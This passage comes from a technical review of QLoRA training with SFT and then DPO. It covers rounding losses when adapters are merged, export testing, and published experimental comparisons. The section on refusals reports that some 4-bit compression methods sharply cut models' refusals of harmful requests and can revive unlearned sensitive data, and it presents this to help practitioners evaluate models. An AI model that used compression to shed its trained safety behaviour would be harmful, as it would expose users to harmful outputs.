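| | 8B | 54.4 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| Writing database queries | 1B | 35.7 | 31.6 | 69.2 |
| | 3B | 83.6 | 80.4 | 72.3 |
| | 8B | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

The 8B model improved on both tasks and the smaller models got worse on both. The differences in mathematics could be chance, since the test has only about 1,300 problems, but chance is a less likely explanation for the differences on the query test, which has nearly 8,000. Kanda and Hatano suspect that the smaller models' adapters had overfitted to the rounding errors. They trained only one adapter per condition, and the 3B model's strangely low score with 16-bit training suggests that individual runs vary a lot.

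Dequantizing the base model before merging, as Hugging Face's older advice suggests, is the safer default because it reproduces the model that the practitioner trained and evaluated. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, merging the adapter into the original weights is also worth trying, but the resulting model needs its own evaluation.

### How rounding erases an update

Rounding the merged weights to 4 bits is riskier because it can erase the adapter's update. For example, suppose NF4 recovers a weight as 0.0197 in a block whose largest absolute value is 0.08. Adding an update of 0.002 gives 0.0217, which scales to 0.271. The nearest levels are 0.2461 and 0.3379. Since 0.271 is below their midpoint of 0.2920, it rounds back to 0.2461, and the software stores the same code as before.

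An upward update to this weight must exceed 0.0037 to change the code. If it does, the weight jumps by 0.0073, the full gap between the levels. Across the block, the threshold ranges from about 0.0032 near zero to 0.012 at the far negative end, where the levels are furthest apart.

Some weights cross a boundary, either because their updates are unusually large or because their block has a small scale. In a block with a maximum of 0.02, the thresholds are a quarter as high, and the same update of 0.002 would move a weight from level 0.2461 to 0.3379. Whether a weight crosses does not depend on its importance to the task. The largest weight in each block sets the scale, so its update can affect the whole block. If that update raises the maximum from 0.08 to 0.081, every recovered weight in the block grows by 1.25%, unless the 8-bit rounding of the scales cancels the change.

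All this assumes that the adapters were merged into the expanded NF4 weights, which start exactly on a level. The original 16-bit weights are spread between the levels, so some are already close to a rounding boundary. An original weight of 0.023 in the first block scales to 0.2875 and rounds to 0.2461. Adding 0.002 to the weight raises the scaled value to 0.3125, which rounds to 0.3379.

If the original weights are spread evenly across a gap of 0.0073, an update of 0.002 pushes about 27% of them over the boundary. Each of those moves by 0.0073, so the average change is still 0.002, but the changes to individual weights are very noisy.

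So the merge that works best in 16 bits is probably the worst starting point for quantizing back to NF4. Someone who needs a new NF4 model should merge into the original weights before rounding. This follows from the arithmetic, not from measurements. Converting to a format with different levels, such as a 4-bit GGUF file, also avoids having weights start exactly on a level, though a model merged from expanded NF4 weights then carries two sets of rounding errors.

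### Why the preference phase is more exposed

DPO usually changes the weights much less than SFT does. In each step, Adam moves each adapter parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. Two epochs of SFT on 5,000 examples make 625 updates, so at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a parameter could move by up to about 0.125. With one epoch of DPO on 10,000 pairs, at 32 pairs per batch and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, it could move by up to about 0.0016, 80 times less.

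For a new DPO adapter with α = 32 on a layer with 4,096 inputs, moving every entry of B by 0.0016 would typically change a weight by about 0.0001. The smallest threshold in the example block is more than 30 times that change. The danger is greatest when someone merges the SFT adapter, rounds the model to 4 bits, trains a new DPO adapter on it and rounds again, because the DPO update alone must then be large enough to move weights across the rounding boundaries.

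Merging can lose very small updates even in 16 bits. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* measured this loss with a deliberately gentle rank-32 adapter on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The typical update was 1.5% of the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 values, and only 2.6% of the weights changed. Merging in bfloat16 lost 66% of the update's overall size. The loss was 88 to 92% in the layers stored in 8 bits and 100% in the layers stored in 4 bits. Early in training, when the adapter was smallest, only 7% of the update survived in bfloat16. The surviving update also pointed in a rather different direction from the trained one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26.

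Rounding to 16 bits affects an ordinary SFT adapter much less than a DPO adapter. For weights near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an SFT update of 0.002 spans about 16 steps, while the estimated DPO update of 0.0001 spans less than one. This is a reason to add the update in 32 bits and, where the software allows it, to save the merged model in float16, whose values are eight times closer together at that size.

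### Measured losses from rounding again

Li and colleagues trained adapters on Llama 3.1 8B in NVFP4, added them to the expanded weights and rounded the result. On sorting banking questions into 77 categories, the model scored 49.2% before training, 93.0% with its adapter and 55.6% after merging and rounding. On writing database queries, the corresponding scores were 62.4%, 70.4% and 60.7%, so the final model was slightly worse than before training.

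More careful rounding didn't necessarily help. Methods that search for the 4-bit weights closest to the merged ones tend to return the original base weights, because those are already in 4 bits and the update is tiny. On gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model in MXFP4, plain rounding lost only 0.8 points on the banking task, while searching for the scales with the smallest error lost 17.3 points. Plain rounding did better there because the update moved 30% of the blocks to a different power-of-two scale, and those blocks preserved nearly all of the improvement.

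GPTQ was the exception, preserving 94% of the gain on the Llama banking task. It rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on sample text close to the original.

These experiments didn't use NF4, and there is much less evidence about bitsandbytes. In a user's test on longform.social, merging an adapter directly into a bitsandbytes 4-bit model produced 525 warnings about rounding errors. The merged model's output matched the adapter version's on none of three prompts, and matched that of the base model before fine-tuning on one.

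The problem is much smaller with 8 bits. The levels in the 8-bit GGUF format are evenly spaced, about 0.0006 apart in a block with a maximum of 0.08, so the update of 0.002 that disappears in NF4 covers about three steps. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 8.5 GB in this format, which makes it a good compromise if the GPU has enough memory.

### Training with the final rounding in view

Including the rounding in training avoids the loss it would cause at export. At each step, the software adds the adapters to the base, rounds the sum exactly as the export will, and computes the training loss with the rounded weights. The gradient passes to the adapters as if no rounding had happened. Small updates still disappear, but the training loss reflects this, so training improves the part that survives.

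In the Nemotron project, a model trained this way scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. A standard adapter trained with the same data, learning rate and objective scored 63.5% after merging, about the same as the untrained model's 63.3% in the same set-up. Both merges kept 34% of the update, so the advantage must have come from training with the model in its final form. Li and colleagues found that this kind of training reduced the drop in score from merging to 0.2 points or less on all four of their models.

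The export has to use the same rounding rule as training. Li and colleagues found that two tools that both round to the nearest value can differ enough to lower the score by about a point. Their method avoids this by leaving the 4-bit codes unchanged and training only the block scales, which it keeps on values that the format can store. Merging then copies those scales without rounding. The method also trained 3.9 times faster per step than rounding every weight. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) also makes the merge exact, using adapters whose entries take only three possible values and which move each weight along the 4-bit grid.

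Some versions of quantisation-aware training recover only part of the accuracy lost to quantisation. PyTorch's *Speeding up QAT by 1.89x with LoRA* reports that simulating the rounding during LoRA training recovered 52.7% of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B otherwise lost.

The Nemotron and Scale-QLoRA experiments trained on example answers, not preference pairs. The DPO loss allows the same approach if the reference model uses the same rounding. But for a small project, serving the NF4 base with its adapters is simpler, because training already used that model.

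### What quantisation does to refusals

A standard 4-bit export can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models, each with at most about 7 billion parameters, with the most precise version available of each model. It measured the quality of ordinary answers by their coherence and their similarity to reference texts, and counted refusals of harmful requests by matching text patterns in the answers and by asking an AI judge.

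In nine of the 45 versions, refusals counted by pattern matching fell by 12 to 68 points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by 68 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 21 for Llama 3.2 3B and 12 for Mistral 7B. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 90% of them, and the same versions had the problem.

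The AI judge's count also shows that the method of compression mattered more than the number of bits, though it puts GPTQ's largest change at 51 points instead of 68:

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals, AI judge's count (points) | Versions rejected for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5 bits (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
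| GGUF, 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

AWQ, like GPTQ, uses sample text to decide how to round. Oddly, GPTQ preserved an adapter well for Li and colleagues but did badly here. One possible reason is that GPTQ rounds to preserve the model's behavior on the sample text, so it may not preserve refusals if the sample contains no harmful requests. If so, including prompts from the preference data in the sample should help. The GGUF files also come from a different software stack, which may explain part of the contrast.

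Compression can raise or lower a model's refusal rate, and it is hard to predict which will happen for a particular model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more, and in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved trustworthiness.

Other trained behaviour can revert too. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that earlier training had made them forget. This is consistent with how rounding works, since such training usually makes small changes to the weights, which rounding can erase. The paper itself proposes making the preservation of aligned behaviour part of the quantisation objective, so that the rounding isn't chosen for numerical accuracy alone. An older method, Q-resafe, repairs a model after quantisation,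 but it needs extra curated data and works only with certain formats.

These studies tested compression on finished models, and none isolates its effect on a QLoRA model after DPO. Their results are still reason enough not to approve a compressed file just because its ordinary answers look fine.

### Testing and recording the version that will run

The final evaluation should use the exact files, precision and serving software that users will get. A good first check is to run the held-out preference pairs through the served model and compare the average log-probability gap (chosen minus rejected) with its values before and after DPO. If the gap was −30 nats after SFT and −18 after DPO, an exported model that gives −27 has kept only a quarter of the change DPO made, even if its answers read well. The evaluation should then repeat the tests that mattered during training, including refusal tests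 if the model is meant to refuse some requests.

An exported model can produce gibberish or never stop generating even when its weights are fine. According to Unsloth's *Troubleshooting Inference*, the most common cause of poor results after export is a chat template that differs from the one used in training. The template should therefore be saved with the model and tokeniser.

It is also important to record the exact version of the base model, because an adapter may load without an error onto a similar model with different weights. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge*, found public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B with undeclared mismatches of this kind, and others that hardly changed the model. Keeping the original adapters after a merge makes it possible to redo the merge for another format without training again.

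## What experiments on the combined pipeline found

In most published experiments, DPO after SFT beats SFT alone, by a little on classification tasks and by more in open-ended chat. It is much harder to tell which part of the pipeline causes the improvement, because few studies trained each model more than once, and hardly any ran the same training at both 4-bit and 16-bit precision.

### What a fair comparison needs

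An experiment on the combined pipeline needs at least four models: the base model alone, after SFT, after DPO, and after both. Comparing the two-phase model with the SFT model shows what DPO adds, and comparing it with the DPO model shows what SFT adds. A fifth model, given more SFT on the chosen answers instead of DPO, is useful for testing whether the improvement depends on the rejected answers.

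All the models should run at the same precision. Otherwise rounding errors may hide an improvement, or training may get credit for repairing them. DPO can also be used to repair this kind of damage deliberately. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) pairs correct answers with a compressed model's own wrong ones as preference data, to recover reasoning ability that compression had damaged.

Every method also needs its own search for a learning rate, and several runs with different random seeds. When Alderete and colleagues tuned the rate for LoRA, its accuracy rose and the standard deviation across runs fell from 1.99 percentage points to 0.65. At 1.99, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. With 15 runs of each method, as in their experiment, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation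 of only 0.7 points.

Alderete and colleagues also used a stricter test of whether two methods are equal: they set a margin of 2 points and checked that the whole confidence interval for the difference fell inside it. Failing to find a significant difference proves little, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one.

Chat evaluations need extra care because judges favour long answers and DPO makes answers longer. Ferrara and colleagues found longer answers in both their 0.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. Changing the judge also changes the scores. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model family, used different judges for its DPO tuning runs and its final evaluation, and warns against comparing the two sets of scores. It reports each tuning run as a change from the run's starting SFT model, a good habit for small projects too.

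### What DPO adds after SFT

The best-known two-phase recipe produced Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B. *Zephyr*, the paper on it, reports that adding DPO greatly raised the model's scores on both chat benchmarks. Extra SFT on the preferred answers made no difference, so the gain depended on comparing them with the rejected answers.

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on NVIDIA's training software, repeated the recipe with different settings. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, its model rose from 6.77 after SFT to 7.60 after DPO, compared with 6.64 to 7.34 in the original. These gains of 0.7 to 0.8 points, found by two teams using different software, are the best evidence that the second phase helps a 7-billion-parameter chat model. But the score doesn't correct for answer length, and neither team used QLoRA in these runs.

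DPO adds much less when the pairs repeat what the SFT examples already contain. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They had 283,011 training examples, and for DPO they used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. These are the accuracies on 40,430 development examples:

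| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% | 87.70% |
| DPO only | 89.46% | – |
| DPO after 3 epochs of SFT | 89.77% | – |
| DPO after SFT had converged | 90.05% | 88.48% |

With full fine-tuning, DPO raised accuracy by 0.18 points, or about 73 examples. The sampling error for a single accuracy on a test of this size is about 0.15 points, so the gain could be due to chance. LoRA's gain of 0.78 points, about 315 examples, is harder to attribute to sampling error. But Feng and Yang ran each setting only once, and they picked the best epoch using the same examples that produced the scores.

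On this task, the two losses are also nearly the same. Write z for the log-odds that the model gives the correct label. With only two labels,

SFT: L = −log σ(z)

DPO, as printed in the paper: L = −log σ(βz)

The printed DPO loss leaves out the reference model, which makes it the SFT loss with the log-odds scaled down by β, here 0.2. This would explain why DPO alone did almost as well as SFT. The main difference is that the gradient of the scaled loss shrinks more slowly as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. When the log-odds are 5, which gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has a magnitude of 0.007 for the SFT loss and 0.054 for the printed DPO loss. Even if the code does include the reference model, the pairs still contain no information beyond the correct label.

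*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared all four models on a more open-ended task. Pant trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. A reward model scored the answers to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts, and cutoffs on its scores determined which answers counted as harmless or helpful.

| Model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
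|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

According to the abstract, the combined model did best on every metric, but SFT alone produced more harmless answers. The combined model's average score on harmful prompts was −3.68, slightly worse than the base model's −3.60. It gave 33 helpful answers to 50 prompts, against 28 for SFT, but that difference of 10 percentage points is only about one standard error. DPO also ran for one epoch, with LoRA adapters, while SFT ran for two. The large improvement from the base model to the SFT model is convincing, but the effect of adding DPO could be due to chance.

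Pant's printed DPO loss lacks the reference model too. This is probably an error in the paper, because he used Hugging Face's TRL library, which includes the reference model. Feng and Yang wrote their own DPO code, so their code may omit it as well.

### Gains that a missing baseline leaves unexplained

*LLUMI* has much better human evaluation but no SFT-only model in its main comparisons. Its developers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to write supportive replies to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a moderated Reddit community. The SFT phase used 42,503 well-rated comments and a rank-8 adapter. For DPO, they merged this adapter into the model and trained a new rank-64 adapter on 4,390 preference pairs, with quality judged mostly from Reddit votes. The DPO loss had β = 0.05 and an added SFT term with weight 1.

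People recruited online then rated the replies from 1 to 5, alongside original Reddit comments and replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The developers turned those ratings into 675 more pairs, ran DPO again, and collected a second round of ratings on different posts.

| Quality | Round | Reddit comments | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 1 | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| | 2 | 1.94 | 3.97 | 4.06 |
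| Actionable advice | 1 | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| | 2 | 1.80 | 4.32 | 4.24 |
| Safety | 1 | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| | 2 | 2.95 | 4.59 | 4.49 |

LLUMI's replies did far better than the Reddit comments and about as well as GPT-5-nano's. But the starting model was already a capable chatbot, and nobody rated its replies before training, so it might have beaten the Reddit comments without the training.

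The second round of DPO has a similar problem. The ratings of ordinary Reddit comments fell sharply between rounds, although no training affected them, so the raters or the posts must have differed. It is more reliable to compare LLUMI with GPT-5-nano within each round. In that comparison, the gap in actionable advice shrank from 0.35 to 0.08, LLUMI's small lead in connection hardly changed, and its small deficit in safety grew slightly.

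Length may explain part of this. Replies averaged 239 words after the first round of DPO and 331 after the second, compared with 155 for GPT-5-nano, and were more repetitive. On a separate set of counselling questions, LLUMI gave unsolicited medical advice more often than the three larger models it was compared with.

The dental project described at the start used QLoRA in both phases. It includes the SFT baseline that LLUMI lacks, but it has no DPO-only model.

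### Whether SFT has to come first

The largest relevant experiment at 7 billion parameters is *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), with more than 300 experiments and five seeds for each. It applied either SFT or DPO to two pretrained models and to instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. No model went through both phases within the experiment, so the instruction-tuned versions stand in for models that have already had SFT. These are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after training on the "helpful" part of BeaverTails, a public preference dataset:

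| Starting model | SFT, QLoRA | SFT, LoRA | DPO, QLoRA | DPO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (pretrained) | 4.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna (LLaMA-1 after instruction tuning) | 8.8% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B (pretrained) | 7.1% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8.1% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 19.0% |

SFT worked better on both pretrained models and DPO on both instruction-tuned ones. On another dataset, using DPO to train the pretrained Mistral 7B to prefer harmless answers cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 39.5% to 14.9%, while SFT on the same data raised it slightly to 40.2%.

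The comparison slightly favors DPO, because the DPO adapters covered every linear layer while the SFT adapters covered only the query and value matrices. This probably exaggerates DPO's advantage on the instruction-tuned models, but it makes the result for pretrained models more convincing, since SFT still beat DPO there.

*Zephyr* reports an even clearer failure, in which models without SFT could not learn from the preference data at all. Feng and Yang's GPT-2 is the exception, which is understandable because they gave it a special output layer with two labels, so it had no answer format to learn first.

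A new SFT phase is unnecessary if the model can already do the task. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, applied DPO directly to Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, two 14-billion-parameter models that their developers had already post-trained. They used 4-bit base weights, rank-16 adapters and a β of 0.1. Each model used news summaries to generate two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The forecast closer to the outcome became the chosen answer.

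### What shuffled labels and class balance reveal about the pairs

Turtel and colleagues included a control that most DPO studies lack. They trained a second copy of each model on the same pairs but chose the winner at random. Any improvement in this copy can't come from knowing which forecast was better. They measured accuracy on 2,300 later questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better:

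| Model | Before training | DPO, random labels | DPO, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Both models beat their random-label copies by a statistically significant amount, so the correct labels mattered. For Phi-4, however, a third of the gain also appeared with random labels. Turtel and colleagues suggest that this model, which had older training data, learned from the news. That seems doubtful, because DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so with random labels most of what the two answers share should cancel out. The random-label gain is also small enough to be chance.

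The labels in these pairs also reward bold forecasts, even when the cautious one is more accurate. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the higher of two forecasts wins 70% of the time, whether the forecasts are 60% and 70% or 70% and 99%. Consistent with this, the share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, but the share that missed by more than 71 points also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%. The average score still improved, probably because the original models were too cautious.

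Both trained models scored about the same as GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Turtel and colleagues take this as parity with a much larger model, but the uncertainty in each comparison is about ±0.013, nearly as large as the gain from training. The experiment gives good evidence that a 4-bit model can learn from preference labels. It didn't include a 16-bit version or a model trained with SFT on the better forecasts, so it can't show how quantisation affected performance or whether DPO was the best use of the data.

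The balance of the labels can matter as much as their accuracy. *From Baselines to Preferences* used transcripts from 189 clinical-style interviews and gave each text one of four labels, which combined signs of anxiety and depression. It compared DPO with two related methods. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the SFT loss and needs no reference model, while KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. The scores are macro-F1, which gives every label equal importance however rare it is, averaged over four runs:

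| Method | LoRA | QLoRA | LoRA, rebalanced data | QLoRA, rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.213 | 0.295 |
| ORPO | 0.271 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| KTO | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

Rebalancing helped DPO and ORPO, most of all DPO with QLoRA. If most of the texts have the same correct label, a model can widen most of its margins by making that label more likely regardless of the text. KTO seems to have ended up doing this. In its best run, its recall averaged exactly 25% over the four labels, which is what a model gets by always giving the same label.

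DPO's best rebalanced run scored 0.349, slightly above the best SFT run at 0.340 and about level with BERT, a much smaller and older model, at 0.352. When labels are instead weighted by frequency, DPO scores only 0.537, well behind SFT at 0.645 and BERT at 0.664. Rebalanced DPO thus seems to do better than the other two on rare labels and worse on common ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious it is to miss a rare case. The study reports SFT and preference training as separate families, so it doesn't show how much DPO changed any particular SFT model.

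Using more pairs does not always help either. In a second experiment, Feng and Yang had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answer and the model's attempt as the rejected one. With one pair for each of 65 sonnets, DPO raised the overlap with Shakespeare's text by 0.28 points on a 100-point scale. With five rejected attempts per sonnet, or 325 pairs, DPO gave no gain.

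*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on tutoring in African languages, found that rejected answers from another small model, Gemma-2-2b, worked better than the trained model's own. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model weak in a subject learns more from preference pairs it didn't generate itself.

### What the adapters change

Hugging Face published its Zephyr recipe in a full fine-tuning version and a QLoRA version, both with SFT followed by one epoch of DPO on the same preference data. This is the closest thing to a public reference result for the pipeline. The model pages, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* and Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, list these settings and held-out results:

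| | QLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Loss | 0.547 | 0.504 |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Margin | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Chosen reward | −0.86 | −1.05 |
| Rejected reward | −1.53 | −2.05 |

The accuracy gap of 1.2 points is no larger than the variation between runs of the same recipe. Users posted two reruns of the full version on Hugging Face, which reached 76.2% and 76.6%. The difference in loss is more consistent, since all three full runs ended between 0.502 and 0.504. QLoRA thus ranked nearly as many pairs correctly, but with a smaller margin between the two responses in each pair.

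It isn't clear that the adapters or the 4-bit weights caused the difference in margins. The runs also differ in learning rate and batch size. Each run started from its own SFT model and used it as the reference, so the margins of 0.66 and 1.00 aren't directly comparable. The pages give no chat scores, so we can't tell from them which model writes better answers.

Both versions show likelihood displacement. The logged log-probabilities imply that β was 0.01, so a chosen reward of −0.86 means that the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by an average of 86 nats with QLoRA. It fell by 105 nats with full fine-tuning. In the QLoRA run, it had risen by about 4.5 nats by step 100, then fell through most of the remaining steps. The standard recipe produces this pattern, so seeing it in the logs of another run does not necessarily indicate a mistake.

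In Feng and Yang's experiment, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.2 points after SFT and 1.6 after DPO, so the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. However, they used a single learning rate for LoRA, only four times the full fine-tuning rate in their direct comparison. Other experiments found that the best ratio was about 10 or more, so a better rate might have closed some of the gap. The gap was smaller in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, where a Llama 3 model after SFT scored 28.93 with full fine-tuning and 28.48 with LoRA on a measure of overlap with reference texts.

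### What quantisation changes

Only a comparison between LoRA and QLoRA can isolate the effect of storing the base model in 4 bits. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* concludes that the two methods perform similarly. This holds on the MMLU exam, and after DPO on BeaverTails, QLoRA matched or slightly beat LoRA in all eight comparisons.

The chat results are less reassuring. LoRA had the higher AlpacaEval win rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons on BeaverTails, averaging 9.6% against QLoRA's 7.4%. The largest gap was for Vicuna after DPO, at 20.4% against 11.9%. Rounding may harm long free-form answers more than multiple-choice ones, because small errors can build up from one token to the next. Or the LoRA models may simply have written longer answers, which the judge would have favoured. The gap appeared after SFT as well as after DPO, so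 it doesn't seem specific to preference training.

The mental-health study is inconclusive on whether QLoRA does better or worse than LoRA. With rebalanced data, QLoRA was 0.08 better for DPO and 0.025 worse for ORPO. There is no obvious reason for rounding to help DPO and hurt ORPO, so these differences are probably due to variation between runs.

Quantisation can do more damage between the phases than during them. *Playpen* (2025), a study of learning through dialogue games, trained Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA SFT and then tried three ways of merging the adapter before DPO. The score combines how often the model plays by the rules with how well it plays:

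| SFT model | Score |
|---|---|
| Adapter kept separate | 46.8 |
| Merged into the original full-precision weights | 47.8 |
| Merged into the 4-bit model, saved in 16 bits | 33.5 |
| Merged into the 4-bit model, saved in 4 bits | 30.1 |

If the merged models ran in 4 bits, as the SFT model did during DPO, this loss is expected from rounding after an adapter is merged into expanded 4-bit weights. If they ran in 16 bits, the result is evidence against the advice to merge into the expanded weights. Either way, a project that merges between phases should test the merged model before starting DPO, because a 13-point loss is far larger than most gains from DPO.

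Newer studies at this scale often use 16-bit training instead of quantisation. For example, *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) applied SFT and then DPO to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA without quantisation.

None of these studies compares the base, SFT-only, DPO-only and two-phase models at both precisions with several seeds. In the 300-experiment study, an SFT run took at most about 20 minutes on one 40 GB GPU, and a DPO run took at most about 90 minutes. At those speeds, the full comparison would take about 33 hours with five seeds (one SFT run and two DPO runs per seed at each precision), plus the time to tune the learning rates.

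## What the finished model can and cannot be relied on to do

The method's firmest guarantee is that training leaves the frozen 4-bit weights unchanged. The model's behaviour with its adapters on depends on the data, the settings and how the training generalises. The method does not guarantee that the result is optimal, that the base model's abilities are preserved, or that bad behaviour is gone, though people often assume these things.

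### What the optimality theorem covers

The claim that DPO finds the best policy for a set of preferences rests on a theorem by Rafailov and colleagues. Given a positive β and a reference model that gives every answer some probability, the theorem shows that the right policy exists. For training to find it, four more conditions have to hold:

| Condition | In a QLoRA run with 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|
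| People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | Approximately, at best |
| The pairs reveal preferences between all the answers the policy might give | No, because most prompts have no pair and the rest usually have one |
| The policy can represent any distribution over answers | No, and neither can full fine-tuning |
| Training reaches the minimum of the loss | No, because most runs stop after about one epoch |

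If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the result of DPO depends heavily on where the answers came from. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the policy that minimises the loss gives extra probability to answers that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. That policy can be very different from the one RLHF would produce.

The limit on what a policy can represent causes trouble even with unlimited, error-free data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this with a single prompt that has three possible answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio

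e^θ : e^−θ : 1

It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. With β = 1, the outcomes are:

| | Reward | Start | Best unrestricted policy | DPO, nearly all pairs compare A and C | DPO, all comparisons equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 33% | 24% | 67% | 21% |
| Answer B | 3 | 33% | 67% | 9% | 48% |
| Answer C | 1 | 33% | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 2.58 | 1.85 | 2.17 |

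When nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO gets the gap between those two right. But this policy can only raise A by lowering B, the best answer, so B almost disappears and the average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward can't end up worse than it started, because the starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that beats it after the penalty must also have a higher reward.

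A rank-16 adapter shares its parameters across all prompts, so fitting the most common kind of comparison can worsen the model's answers on rarer kinds. It therefore helps to check that the preference pairs cover every kind of comparison that matters, including those that are hard to collect.

Even a perfect run can produce a policy that prefers the rejected answer. At the optimum, the gap between the two log-probabilities (chosen minus rejected) is

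gap in the best policy = gap in the reference model + reward difference / β

If the reward difference is 2, β = 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 30 nats, the best policy still favours that answer by 10 nats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases.

Their formula supports a weaker conclusion. RLHF's best policy gives the rejected answer the same 10-nat advantage, as they acknowledge, and DPO reaches the same gap if the labels reflect the share of people who prefer each answer. The methods still agree, but on a policy that people wouldn't call aligned with their preferences. "Optimal" here means the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model, so a poor SFT model can make the optimum poor too.

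### Prompts and answers outside the pairs

*C2-DPO* (2025) and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) note that the DPO loss fixes only the relation between a pair's two probabilities, so both can fall while other answers, good or bad, become more likely. In the experiments of *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), the outcome depended on the reference model, the data mix and the dataset size. When the dataset was small relative to the model's capacity, IPO could raise the probability of chosen answers while lowering that of rejected ones. In other cases, the probability shifted to answers unlike those in the data.

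*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the KL penalty may not prevent large changes outside the preference dataset. DPO enforces the penalty only on the answers in that dataset, so the divergence over the policy's own answers has no upper bound if the reference model covers the possible answers poorly. The usual argument that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the implicit reward to be right for every prompt and answer, but supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average, for data like the training data.

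A low average DPO loss on held-out pairs does not guarantee that the model gives good answers. Suppose the reference model gives some terrible answer with a probability of one in a million, and training mistakenly raises this answer's reward by 2 while leaving all other rewards equal. At β = 0.1, its probability relative to the others grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the model now gives this answer 99.8% of the time. The held-out pairs would almost certainly not include the answer, so the loss would look fine, but sampling a few answers from the model would reveal the problem.

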